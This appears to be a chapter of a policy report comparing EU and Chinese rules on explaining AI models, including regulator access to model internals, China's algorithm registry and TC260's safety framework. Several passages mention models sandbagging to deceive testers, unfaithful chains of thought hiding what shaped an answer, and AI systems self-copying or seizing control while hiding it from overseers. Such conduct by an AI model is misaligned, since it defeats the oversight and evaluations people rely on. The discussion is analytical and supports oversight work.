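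### Documentation of general-purpose models

Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to keep two sets of documents. Annex XI lists what the AI Office can request, and Annex XII lists what goes to downstream providers, the companies that build the model into their own products. The transparency chapter of the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice combines both lists in one form and marks who may see each item. Under the chapter, as reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), model providers also give downstream providers further information on request, normally within 14 days, if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limits. The AI Office must state a legal basis and purpose when it asks for documents. The public is entitled to a summary of the training content, and the code only encourages companies to publish more. Providers of open-source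 models do not have to keep either set of documents if they meet certain conditions, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

One phrase in Annex XI comes close to requiring an account of a model's internals. Along with the architecture, the number of parameters and the training methods, the provider must describe what it designed the model to optimise and "the relevance of the different parameters, as applicable". In machine learning, "parameters" usually means the weights, and nobody could describe the relevance of each weight in a model with billions of them. Annex IV, which covers documents for high-risk systems, uses the same phrase about parameters, and there it more naturally means the factors that a system takes into account. The words "as applicable" would in any case let a provider omit any description it cannot give.

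Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced capabilities. The Act presumes this risk if training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect them from theft. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. They can do this by sending it prompts and reading the answers.

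None of these five articles requires anyone to know how a model computes its outputs internally, so a company could truthfully complete every document for a network it does not understand. Knowing the internals might help the company find a risk that ordinary tests miss, but the Act leaves the choice of method largely open.

### Model internals in the Code of Practice

The code's Safety and Security chapter gives more detail about methods. The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with Articles 53 and 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories to the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list, and companies that do not sign must show compliance in some other way. The experts who led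 the drafting say in a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page that they expected only about 5 to 15 providers to fall under the systemic-risk duties.

The word "interpretability" does not appear in the chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, and "explainability" appears once. Chain-of-thought reasoning, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer, gets more attention. The passages on explainability, chains of thought and access to internals differ a good deal in force:

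| Place in the chapter | What it covers | Force |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 3.5 | Giving outside evaluators access to the chains of thought of models on the market, where these exist | Commitment, with an exception for models no riskier than an earlier safe one |
| Measure 3.5 | Monitoring chains of thought that the company hides from others | Example |
| Measure 5.1 | Filtering out training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful | Example |
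| Measure 5.1 | New techniques for achieving transparency into chain-of-thought reasoning | Example |
| Measure 7.3 | Telling the AI Office what access evaluators had | Commitment |
| Measure 7.5 | Reporting that a model's chain of thought has become harder for people to read | Example of what to report under a commitment |
| Glossary, "internal validity" | Using readable reasoning that represents the model's "inner workings" | Option for showing that an evaluation is sound |
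| Appendix 1.3.3 | Lack of appropriate explainability or transparency as a possible source of risk | Factor to consider when identifying risks |
| Appendix 3.4 | Giving evaluation teams activations, gradients, logits and chains of thought | Commitment to adequate access; each item only "as appropriate" |

Reading a model's chain of thought does not give an evaluator access to the computation behind it. In the experiment described earlier, Claude 3.7 Sonnet often left out the hint that had changed its answer, so an evaluator who read only its reasoning would have missed the hint's influence. The drafters knew of this problem, since they give unfaithful chains of thought as an example of an undesirable tendency. They still made access to the written reasoning a firmer commitment than any work to check whether it is faithful.

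Appendix 3.4, which refers to activations, gradients and logits, is the passage most relevant to interpretability researchers. Activations are the numbers a network's units pass on as it processes an input. Gradients show how much a result would change if one of the network's numbers changed slightly. Logits are the raw scores a language model uses to choose its next word. Researchers can use all three to begin studying how a model reaches its answers.

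Two glossary definitions determine how much access the appendix requires. "Including" introduces a minimum list of what the duty to give adequate access covers, but the list applies only "as appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. A company could reasonably withhold activations from a team that only wants to know whether a model will answer questions about nerve agents. It would have a weaker case for withholding them if the team suspected that the model was hiding capabilities, because the model's answers alone might not reveal this.

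Under Appendix 3.5, independent outside evaluators are also entitled to adequate access. A company does not need these evaluators if its new model is no riskier than an earlier safe one, or if it searches early and finds nobody qualified. Evaluators who examine models after release, under Measure 3.5, get less access. They can study the model's written reasoning and a version with fewer safeguards, but the measure does not mention activations. The company can provide this access through an application programming interface (API), which lets evaluators send requests to the model and receive its answers.

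The chapter's examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, simulations and attempts to provoke dangerous behaviour, but not inspection of internal computation. However, signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state-of-the-art", which the glossary defines as the forefront of research, beyond current best practice. They must also use techniques of that standard to reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by deliberately underperforming. If reading activations became the leading way to detect such deception, signatories would arguably have to use it, even without an amendment.

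Other passages suggest that the drafters did not expect deep understanding of this kind. A company can skip some of the work on a new model if the model is no riskier than an earlier reference model and the company has "sufficient visibility" into the earlier one. The chapter assumes a company has such visibility into every model it developed itself. Interpretability researchers would not accept that assumption, because a company can have a model's weights without understanding them.

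The duty that comes closest to requiring an explanation of a model's behaviour applies after a serious incident. Under Measure 9.2, a company must send the AI Office a root cause analysis that describes the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to those outputs, including the inputs and any failure of safeguards. The company only has to report this to the best of its knowledge, so it can leave the internal cause unexplained if it has not found it.

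### What the Commission can inspect

The Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their providers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Under Article 91, it can demand documents and other information. Under Article 92 (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), it can evaluate a model if that information is insufficient to judge compliance. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. It can appoint independent experts to carry out these evaluations.

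To evaluate a model, the Commission can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". With an API, evaluators can only vary the input and compare the outputs. Source code describes the network's architecture and perhaps how the company trained it, but developers normally store the trained weights in separate files, so an evaluator with the code but not the weights could not run the model that people use.

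Article 92 does not mention weights or activations, but its phrase "further appropriate technical means" is broad enough to include them. Recital 1 of the implementing regulation on model evaluations, published on EUR-Lex, describes the power in much the same terms. The Commission could also argue that it should get at least as much access as the evaluators in Appendix 3.4, who can get activations where necessary. A provider would probably reply that its weights are its most valuable secret and that outside tests are enough. Letting the experts work on the provider's own computers might satisfy both, since they could record and change activations without taking a copy of the model. The power therefore plausibly covers a model's internals, but this depends on how Article 92 is interpreted.

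The Commission also needs people who can use such access. In July 2025, the safety chapter's drafters called for the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. By August 2026, the office had appointed Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at Oxford, as its lead scientific adviser, and its panel of 60 independent experts had met for the first time, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

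### The first requests for information

The AI Office first used its new powers in late August 2026, when it sent requests for information. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which is probably wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. The requests came a few weeks after several widely reported security incidents at large AI laboratories.

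Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training content nor taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. None of the reported topics concerns how models work internally, although a full answer about independent evaluations might show whether outside experts had seen more than a model's outputs.

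On 11 October the Arabic news site Arab48 reported that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. It said the replies concerned safety and security, whereas Mondaq links the figure of 30 to training summaries and copyright. The Commission has not named the companies, and the requests do not mean that any of them has broken the law. If a reply about a general-purpose model is insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model under Article 92, and would then have to decide how much access to request.

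## China's binding rules on algorithms: public notices and filings with the state

Since March 2022, China has required companies that run influential online services to send the government information about their algorithms without being asked. The European Commission, by contrast, has to ask a company before it learns much about a model. China's requirement comes from provisions on recommendation algorithms, which choose and order what people see online, from videos and search results to the jobs that a delivery app offers its drivers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued the provisions with three other agencies. Two other sets of rules also call for explanations: the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL), in force since November 2021, which covers automated decisions about individuals, and measures from 2023 that cover generative AI.

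### Duties and encouragement in the recommendation rules

Companies "shall" do most of what the provisions ask, but some passages only encourage them. The main passages on information and explanation are as follows, in the numbering of DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), a translation by a Stanford University project:

| Article | Force | What the company does | Who benefits |
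|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Must | Publishes the rules of its recommendation service | The public |
| 12 | Encouraged | Makes its search, ranking and display rules more transparent and explainable | Users |
| 16 | Must | Tells users about the service and publishes its basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms | Users and the public |
| 17 | Must | Offers an off switch, lets users delete the tags that describe them, and explains uses that greatly affect their interests | Users |
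| 24 | Must, if the service can influence or mobilise the public | Files details of the algorithm and a self-assessment | The CAC |
| 28 | Must | Keeps records and gives inspectors technical and data support | Inspectors |

Article 12 contains the word *kejieshixing*, which DigiChina translates with yet another English word, "understandability". Under this article, companies should make their rules explainable, such as one that ranks newer posts higher, rather than the model that applies them. The provisions set no penalty for ignoring the article, because neither of the two articles on violations lists it. *Regulation of Algorithmic Decision-Making in China* (Wang, 2024) cites Articles 7 and 12 together for a requirement to disclose the rules of ranking and selection. Article 7 does make this disclosure compulsory, but a company could arguably comply by publishing rules that few people can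 understand.

Article 16 is firmer, requiring companies to publish "the basic principles, purposes and motives, main operational mechanisms" of the service, but only "in a suitable manner", which lets them decide how much detail to give. A video app could probably comply by publishing a general notice that it recommends videos similar to those users have finished watching, without explaining why a particular video appeared.

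Article 17 lets users turn off algorithmic recommendations without needing to know how the algorithm ranked the videos they see, and the company must then stop the service immediately. The same article requires a company to "give an explanation and bear related liability" when its algorithm has a major influence on users' rights and interests. It does not set a deadline or describe what the explanation should contain.

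A company that breaks Article 16 or 17 first gets a warning or public criticism and an order to correct the breach. If it refuses, or the case is serious, the authorities can suspend updates to its service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine is negligible for a large platform, so suspension is the more serious penalty. Breaches of the PIPL carry far heavier penalties. Wang puts the maximum fine for serious cases at 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of the previous year's turnover.

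### The right to an explanation in Article 24 of the PIPL

The shopkeeper's bank would probably fall outside the recommendation rules, which cover algorithms that provide information to users over the internet. If she lived in China, she would rely on Article 24 of the PIPL instead. Its first paragraph requires transparent decision-making and "fairness and justice of the results", as the compliance company Prighter translates it in *Rules for Handling Personal Information*. The paragraph also prohibits unreasonable differences in price between customers. The second paragraph gives people a way to avoid personalised marketing.

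Under the third paragraph, as Wang describes it, a person can ask for an explanation when an automated decision has a significant impact on her rights and interests. She can also object to a decision made solely by automated means. The word "solely" limits the right to object but not the right to an explanation, whereas under the GDPR it limits both. The shopkeeper could therefore argue that she is owed an explanation even if a loan officer looked at her score before refusing her. The text also supports a possible reply from the bank, that the PIPL defines automated decision-making as a computer program analysing a person and making a decision, and a program that only advises the officer does not fit that definition.

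Chinese lawyers complain more about the right's vagueness than about its scope. In *算法透明层次论* ("On the Levels of Algorithmic Transparency"), 安 (An, 2023) calls Article 24 too general and abstract and says it leaves key questions unanswered. An distinguishes model-centred from user-centred transparency, and transparency built into a model from transparency added afterwards. A bank could offer the shopkeeper any of these and claim to have followed Article 24.

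刘彬华 (Liu Binhua) and 赵琛琛 (Zhao Chenchen) (2024), from a district court in Shanghai, argue in *算法解释规则的司法续造与审查* that the third paragraph lacks rules for applying it, which leaves judges without settled standards for reviewing explanations. They propose that a judge first ask whether the decision really had a major impact. If it did, the judge would consider whether the content of the explanation was lawful, reasonable and within proper limits, and how full it had to be in that setting. Liability would follow the ordinary rules of civil law. The law does not require anyone to use this test.

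Public agencies have the same duties as companies under the PIPL, including the duty to explain. *China* (2026), a country report on automated decisions in public administration, identifies implementation as the biggest problem, and apparently no citizen has yet sued an agency over such a decision. Wan and Peng (2024) write in *Research on Implementing Algorithm Transparency through Standardization* that companies facing lawsuits resist demands for transparency by citing trade secrets and privacy, and that courts have no clear standard for dealing with these defences.

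### A court rejects a filing as an explanation

The most informative Chinese ruling on explanations came from a lawsuit over a post that an online platform had hidden. In a couple of hundred characters, a user called Tang had suggested that students learn to drive during a quiet holiday because they would have little time once they started work. The platform's detection software classified the post as containing unlabelled AI-generated text, so the platform hid it and banned Tang from posting for a day. Tang appealed to the platform without success, then sued it for breach of contract, saying that no AI had been involved.

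The Beijing Internet Court decided for Tang and published the case in *涉人工智能典型案例* (2025), a collection of eight rulings on AI. The court accepted that the user agreement allowed the platform to check posts for AI-generated text. It would normally expect an author to show evidence of human work, such as a draft or source file. But people don't keep drafts of off-the-cuff answers, so the court found it unreasonable to ask Tang for one. Because the platform controlled the software and judged the result, it had to justify its decision.

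The platform gave the court the algorithm's filing information, the kind of record that companies submit to the CAC, but the judges could not establish that this record was related to the dispute. The platform also cited a human review, in which staff had looked for very obvious signs of human emotion in the text. The judges found that this standard had no scientific basis and was not very convincing. They held that the platform had not given a "moderate" (适度) explanation of the basis for its decision and its result, and ordered it to restore the post and delete the record of the violation. The platform appealed but later withdrew the appeal.

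Like the Court of Justice in CK's case, the Beijing court wanted an explanation of the particular decision. It did not describe what explanation would have been enough, though "moderate" suggests it would not have demanded the source code. The platform might have done better by showing which features of the text the detector had reacted to and how often it wrongly flags short posts written by people.

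The case carries limited weight as a precedent. China IP Law Update's *Early Jurisprudence from Beijing on the Intersection of Artificial Intelligence, Copyright and Personality Rights*, which translates the collection, says that such "typical cases" guide lower courts without binding them, and that those the Supreme People's Court did not select, such as this one, may have less authority. Tang's claim was contractual, and the published summary does not mention Article 24 of the PIPL. A judge hearing a claim under Article 24 could use the same reasoning, but would still have to decide whether a hidden post and a one-day ban are a significant impact.

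Disputes like Tang's may become more common. Since 1 September 2025, the CAC's measures on labelling AI-generated content have required platforms to look for signs of AI generation and mark suspected material. The platforms' detection software will sometimes be wrong, and again only the platform will be able to explain why.

### Generative AI and what inspectors can ask

The 2023 measures apply to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. They require providers to make these services more transparent by effective means suited to the type of service, but don't define transparency. According to Wang, Article 10 requires providers to disclose the intended users, occasions and purposes of their services and take steps to stop people from relying on them too much. A chatbot company can do all this on a web page without helping users understand a particular answer.

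Under Article 19 of the measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain the sources, size and types of its training data, the rules for labelling it, and how its algorithm works. The provider must also give inspectors the technical help and data they need. The measures give users no similar right.

The Chinese phrase for how the algorithm works is 算法机制机理, literally the algorithm's "mechanisms and principles". The duty is probably less closely related to mechanistic interpretability than it looks, even though the most common Chinese name for that research also contains *jizhi* (机制, "mechanisms"). Article 8 of the recommendation rules uses the same phrase in a list of things companies must check regularly: "algorithmic mechanisms, models, data, and application outcomes". Since the list includes models separately, the mechanisms are more likely to be the design of the service, such as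 the order in which it filters a question, generates an answer and screens the result. An inspector could still ask what happens inside the network. A company that did not know could truthfully reply with a description of the design, and Article 19 sets no standard for rejecting that reply.

Providers whose chatbots could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file their algorithms. Scholars disagree about how much power this gives the state. ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* quotes the legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang, who says lawyers have observed that many companies now only have to register their assessments with local CAC offices and do not need a licence. It also quotes Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, who thinks regulators came to treat registration more like licensing.

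The recommendation rules read like a registration system. A company files within ten working days after starting its service, and the CAC must accept a complete file within 30 working days. But if officials in practice hold back a chatbot until they are satisfied, as Sheehan's account implies, then an explanation to the state, though not to users, becomes a condition of doing business.

### Weibo's filing for its trending list

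Weibo, a social network, has a "hot search" list of the topics that are attracting most attention. Its filing was one of the first 30 that the CAC made public, in August 2022. Sheehan and Du (2022), in *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, report that a typical public entry was a single page with six short answers, including one on the algorithm's fundamentals and another on its operating mechanism. Weibo's description amounts to this formula:

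popularity = (search + discussion + dissemination) × interaction rate

The formula is easy to follow, but nobody outside Weibo can use it to check the list, because the entry, as Sheehan and Du describe it, gives neither the interaction rates nor the way Weibo calculates them or counts the points. A small difference in the rate can change the ranking. Suppose one topic has 50 points for search, 20 for discussion and 10 for dissemination, and its interaction rate is 1.2. Its popularity is 80 × 1.2 = 96, which puts it above a second topic with 30 points for each and a rate of 1, whose popularity is 90. With a rate of 1.1, the first topic would have a popularity of 88 and rank below the second. Sheehan and Du remark that someone who knew nothing about the algorithm could more or less have guessed the description.

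The formula also seems to leave out any decisions by Weibo's staff. Article 11 of the recommendation rules requires companies to have mechanisms for manual intervention and to present content that fits "mainstream value orientations" in prominent places, including hot search terms. If Weibo's staff promote or remove topics under this article, their choices can matter more than any of the formula's four quantities. The formula could therefore describe the software accurately and still misdescribe how a topic reaches the top of the list.

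The CAC receives more information than the public does. Sheehan and Du inferred this from screenshots in the registry's user manual. Companies had to name every open-source and self-built dataset used to train the model and say where the data came from. They also had to state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information, and upload a self-assessment of its security. Two more sections were titled "Algorithm Strategy" and "Algorithm Risk and Prevention Mechanism", but the manual did not show what companies had to write in them.

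Neither version appears to describe a model's internal computation. The public entry gives a scoring rule. The parts of the confidential version shown in the manual cover what went into the model, its purpose and its risks. As of December 2022, Sheehan and Du found no evidence for some observers' assumption that filing gave the government access to the code. The unseen sections may require more technical detail, and the CAC may have changed the form since, especially for chatbots. But an official could not tell from a list of datasets what a network had learned from them.

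Officials may also struggle to understand the information they receive. Sheehan and Du cite a report of a meeting at which staff of ByteDance, TikTok's owner, resorted to metaphors and simplified language to explain their algorithms to the CAC. Sheehan and Du still see value in the registry, because officials who know roughly which algorithms exist can find out what else to ask.

### Three recipients, and the advantages of one of them

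刘 distinguishes three forms of explanation by recipient, and they fit these rules well. Individuals can ask for an explanation under Article 24 of the PIPL or receive one under Article 17 of the recommendation rules. The public gets the statement of principles and the short registry entry, which companies must link to from their websites and apps. The authorities get the full file, the self-assessment and the answers to inspectors' questions.

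刘 treats the three as suited to different settings, such as medicine, finance and recommendations. The binding rules also differ in how precisely they define each one and how strictly they enforce its accuracy. A company has ten working days to report a change in its filing. If it obtained the filing by hiding relevant facts or submitting false material, the CAC can cancel the filing and, in serious cases, fine the company and suspend its updates. The recommendation rules have no comparable clause on giving a user a false explanation, although doing so might break the company's general duty of good faith.

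Inspectors are also the only recipients who can test an explanation against the company's records and systems. They must keep trade secrets confidential, which removes a common reason for refusing access. The recommendation rules do not require them to decide how much to pass on to the person affected, whereas the authority or court in CK's dispute must make that decision.

Some Chinese researchers think the state could supervise algorithms without any explanation from the company. In *如何实现“黑箱”下的算法治理?* ("How to Govern Algorithms under a Black Box?"), 张楠 (Zhang Nan), 闫涛 (Yan Tao) and 张腾 (Zhang Teng) (2024) recorded the recommendations a user would see on platforms and compared them. They found that the differences could be measured, and proposed that regulators run such tests on a large scale. These tests could catch a platform that charged regular customers more, whatever the company claimed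 in its filing, but would be less useful for finding out why it did so.

### Control of platforms or protection of people

These rules can be read as a way to control information and the companies that distribute it. Article 6 tells companies to "uphold mainstream value orientations" and "vigorously disseminate positive energy", terms that only officials can define. The filing requirement also supports this reading, because it applies to services that can influence public opinion or mobilise people, rather than to those that can ruin someone's finances. O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan (2023), in *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance*, add that some requirements are so vague that they mainly transfer power from companies to regulators, who can then demand whatever changes they like.

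On the other reading, the rules protect people whom platforms treat badly. A whole chapter on users' rights protects the pay and rest of workers who get their jobs from an algorithm and prohibits companies from using customers' habits to charge them unfair prices. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, counts investigative journalism among the influences on Chinese AI rules, which suggests that officials were responding partly to public complaints. A Chinese commentary translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, *算法推荐终于可关闭,中国规定开世界先河*, praises the option to turn off algorithmic recommendations as a response to users' needs and a global first, though it expects problems in putting the rules into practice. Even the filings give this reading some support, since Sheehan and Du found that some dealt with harm to vulnerable groups such as migrant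 food-delivery workers.

The agencies' changes to the draft are mixed evidence of whether the rules aim at control or protection. According to DigiChina, the agencies added protection for elderly users and a ban on using algorithms for monopolistic behaviour, but deleted a ban on "discriminatory or biased user tags". The final text still prohibits tags based on unlawful or harmful information. A government interested only in control would have had little reason to make the two additions, but one interested mainly in protection would have kept the ban on discriminatory tags.

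Consumers very rarely win cases over personalised overcharging, known in Chinese as *shashu* (roughly "fleecing the regulars"), according to 温 (Wen) and 朱 (Zhu) (2025) in *从消费者权到个人信息保护*. They consider the first paragraph of Article 24 the central provision against it. They also describe a newer version in which platforms exclude loyal customers from promotions instead of raising their prices. A customer who sees only her own price has trouble proving either practice. Wang expects the CAC, with its expertise and technical means, to enforce the rules more efficiently than individuals can.

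The two readings are compatible, because a regulator that knows a lot about an algorithm can use that knowledge both to protect users and to control what they see. But users depend on how the regulator chooses to use it. Sheehan and Du observe that citizens are not invited to assess algorithms for bias through the registry, and that the government decides what counts as a risk.

A campaign that the CAC and three other agencies ran from November 2024 to February 2025 served both purposes. They told platforms to publish how their trending lists worked and to keep logs that could be used to verify the published account. Delivery companies had to publish their rules for estimating times, calculating fees and planning routes. Article 12 only encourages explainability, but during the campaign, at least, it became close to mandatory. Delivery drivers stood to learn more about the software that dispatches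 them because officials had demanded it on their behalf. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for stronger monitoring of AI risks but gives people no new right to demand such explanations themselves.

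## China's AI Safety Governance Framework: poor explainability as a safety risk

China's binding rules require companies to explain their services and some of their decisions, mainly so that users can object and officials can supervise. The AI Safety Governance Framework is not binding, but it treats a model that people cannot explain as a safety risk in itself. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published version 1.0 in September 2024 and has issued a new version every September since.

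### Who writes the framework

TC260 says it wrote the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) to implement the Global AI Governance Initiative, which President Xi Jinping launched in October 2023. The national computer emergency response centre, CNCERT/CC, organised the work on version 2.0 under the CAC's guidance, according to the official announcement translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer's *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025) notes that the acknowledgements name leading laboratories and universities as well as companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. TC260 also worked on version 3.0 under the CAC's guidance, and the drafters included the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and a technical centre of the CAC, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026).

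The framework sets no penalty for companies that ignore it. Mark calls the guidance in version 1.0 "non-binding yet helpful", and Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 with the voluntary risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Geopolitechs observes that the CAC has not hurried to issue new binding rules since those on generative AI, and instead keeps its influence through TC260's yearly updates. But Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn its guidance into technical standards and regulation much faster than the United States does. The framework's wording on explainability could therefore become the starting point for a later rule.

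### What is dangerous about a black box

In version 1.0, TC260 separates the risks inherent in AI technology from those that arise when people use it. Six of the inherent risks concern models and algorithms. TC260 lists "risks of explainability" first, followed by bias, weak robustness, theft and tampering, unreliable output, and adversarial attacks, but does not say that the order reflects importance.

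The Framework explains this risk in only two sentences. It says that deep learning has complex internal workings and turns inputs into outputs through a black-box or at best grey-box process, which makes the outputs "unpredictable and untraceable". When something goes wrong, it says, people struggle to correct it quickly or to trace its origin "for accountability".

Prediction, correction and accountability are different problems, and only some of them require understanding the model. Suppose the shopkeeper's bank updates its scoring model and the new version starts rejecting every florist. The bank can correct this and find out who is responsible without knowing what happens inside the network. To correct it, the bank can go back to the old version, which TC260 advises developers to make possible. To find out who is responsible, the bank needs records of who supplied the update and who approved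 it. TC260 also asks service providers to check that responsibility can be traced through any AI models that a product uses.

Prediction is harder because, unless the bank knows why the model became biased against florists, it cannot be sure that the next version will assess bakers properly. The bank could test the next version on fictional bakers, but only if someone thought to check how it treats them.

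### One sentence on how to explain a model

TC260 gives its technical remedy in a single sentence. It calls for constantly improving the explainability and predictability of AI systems, so that people receive a clear account of their "internal structure, reasoning logic, technical interfaces, and output results", one "accurately reflecting the process by which AI systems produce outcomes".

This is closer to mechanistic interpretability than anything in the binding rules on algorithms. Researchers in that field study exactly the internal structure and reasoning of models, and the final clause is in effect a demand for faithfulness, much like the European Court's phrase "actually applied". But a company could also meet most of the sentence with ordinary paperwork:

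| TC260's words | An answer from ordinary documentation | An answer from research on the model's internals |
|---|---|---|
| Internal structure | How many layers the network has, and of what type | Which concepts the network has formed and how they connect |
| Reasoning logic | Which factors usually matter most | Which steps of computation produced the score |
| Technical interfaces | What the bank's software sends to the model and gets back | Nothing further |
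| Output results | What a score of 540 means | Why this applicant scored 540 |

The inclusion of technical interfaces supports the modest reading, because they concern the software around a model and are what a technical manual would cover. But the clause about accuracy supports the demanding reading, because a manual can describe every layer correctly without explaining how the network reached a result.

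TC260 does not specify a method of explanation, a test that an explanation must pass, or a sufficient level of accuracy. It also sets no end point for "constantly improved", so a company that knows almost nothing about its model could claim to follow the advice by knowing slightly more the next year.

Inspectors would need a much more specific requirement. For example, if a bank said it refused an applicant mainly because of debt, a standard could require that changing the debt figure move the score more than a comparable change in any other factor in at least 95 of 100 sampled cases. This would test the explanation of the model's output. To test an explanation of its reasoning, inspectors would also have to intervene inside the network, which researchers can so far do for only part of what a large model does.

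It is also unclear who should explain AI decisions. TC260 addresses its technical measures to developers, service providers and users together, then ends version 1.0 with separate advice for each group. The developers built the network and are best placed to study it, but none of the ten items for them mentions explainability. TC260 instead asks them to assess bias, run safety tests and write detailed test reports. It asks service providers, many of whom run a model that another company developed, to "prepare explanatory plans when AI decisions exert significant impact". The condition resembles the one in Article 24 of the PIPL, but TC260 asks only for a plan to explain decisions.

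### Disclosure as a separate task

TC260 lists disclosure to users under its measures for AI systems, not its measures for models. It says companies should "properly disclose the principles, capacities, application scenarios, and safety risks" of their products and label what the products generate. Service providers should also publish each product's limitations and intended users.

Version 1.0 of the framework separates explainability from transparency, which is useful because a company might do well on one and badly on the other. Recital 27 of the EU's AI Act treats explainability as part of transparency.

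Version 1.0 does not provide for explaining individual decisions to ordinary users. It advises them to read the terms of service and keep their expectations reasonable. It advises organisations in sensitive sectors, such as government departments, to record each case in which staff reject an AI decision and to analyse the inconsistencies. If the bank followed this advice and found that loan officers kept overruling low scores for new shops, it would have learned something about the model's weaknesses without examining its internals.

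### Loss of control, at the other end of the list

The last risk listed in version 1.0 is that AI may become uncontrollable. TC260 describes systems "autonomously acquiring external resources", copying themselves, becoming self-aware and trying to seize control from humans. It lists this under ethical risks, separately from the black-box problem.

A table at the end of version 1.0 matches each risk with measures against it. For loss of control, it lists one technical measure, efficient emergency management and control for AI in key sectors. It lists explainability research for the risks from models and algorithms, but not for loss of control. From a safety researcher's point of view, this is a serious omission, because emergency controls work only after somebody has noticed a problem, and a system trying to escape control would have a reason to hide it. Part of the hope behind mechanistic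 interpretability is that people could detect such an attempt from the system's computation before it showed in behaviour.

The table is not strong evidence that the drafters saw no connection, because some of its other pairings are odd. It lists protection against tampering as the remedy for users being unable to tell whether they are dealing with AI, although labels would be the obvious remedy. Its remedies for deliberately planted backdoors include disclosure of a product's principles and risks, which a saboteur is unlikely to provide.

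The passage on research comes close to connecting explainability with the risk of an AI acquiring resources nobody meant it to have. TC260 wants more explainability and predictability "to prevent malicious consequences resulting from unintended decisions made by AI systems", and acquiring such resources would surely be an unintended decision. TC260 also calls for research on transparency, trustworthiness and error correction, drawing on machine learning theory, training methods and human-computer interaction. Mechanistic interpretability would fit under the first of these, but the passage doesn't mention it or set a budget or timetable for any of the work.

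*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no definition of "loss of control" for AI in the Chinese literature, so it started from the general meaning of control. It adopted a definition under which control requires both a clear and accurate assessment of a thing and the ability to correct its course. On that definition, explaining a model would contribute to control by helping people assess it before they had any reason to shut it down.

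### Off switches and risk grades in version 2.0

SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European standards project in China, explains that TC260 kept the overall structure in September 2025 but added considerable detail. A third category now covers wider effects on society and the environment, such as job losses. Guidance for each stage of an AI system's life replaced the separate advice for developers, providers and users. Geopolitechs compares the first version to a declaration and the second to an instruction manual. It lists explainability among the technical measures in version 2.0, along with adversarial training, watermarks and kill switches. A company can follow all of its examples from the new guidance without understanding its model: restoring old versions, checking outside tools for vulnerabilities, keeping logs and adding watermarks.

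Version 2.0 of the framework gives loss of control much more attention than the previous version did. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists human control first, so that at critical stages "humans retain the final decision-making authority". Version 2.0 also suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, considered the discussion of extreme risks one of the most important changes.

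Off switches have a clear advantage over explanations because engineers can test them now, by pressing the button and seeing whether the system stops. Final authority over decisions, however, depends on explainability, which TC260 lists separately from the human control it puts first. A loan officer who is allowed to overrule every score but cannot tell a sound score from a faulty one has little ability to use that authority.

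Version 2.0 also grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious. According to both SESEC and Sheehan and Singer, the grade depends on three factors: how intelligent the system is, what people use it for, and how widely they use it. Whether anyone understands the system is not a factor. If the shopkeeper's bank replaced its neural network with a scorecard that anyone could read, the grade might fall because a scorecard counts as less intelligent. But if researchers fully explained the network, its grade would apparently stay the same. A company would gain nothing under this scheme by paying for such research, even though TC260 has treated poor explainability as a risk since 2024.

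### From guidance to standards

TC260 moves quickly when it knows what it wants to standardise. It published a draft plan of AI safety standards four months after version 1.0, and some standards on labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025, according to Sheehan and Singer. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, it asked organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. Labels suit standardisation because software can detect whether a file carries the right one, whereas nobody has an equally simple way to detect whether an explanation is true.

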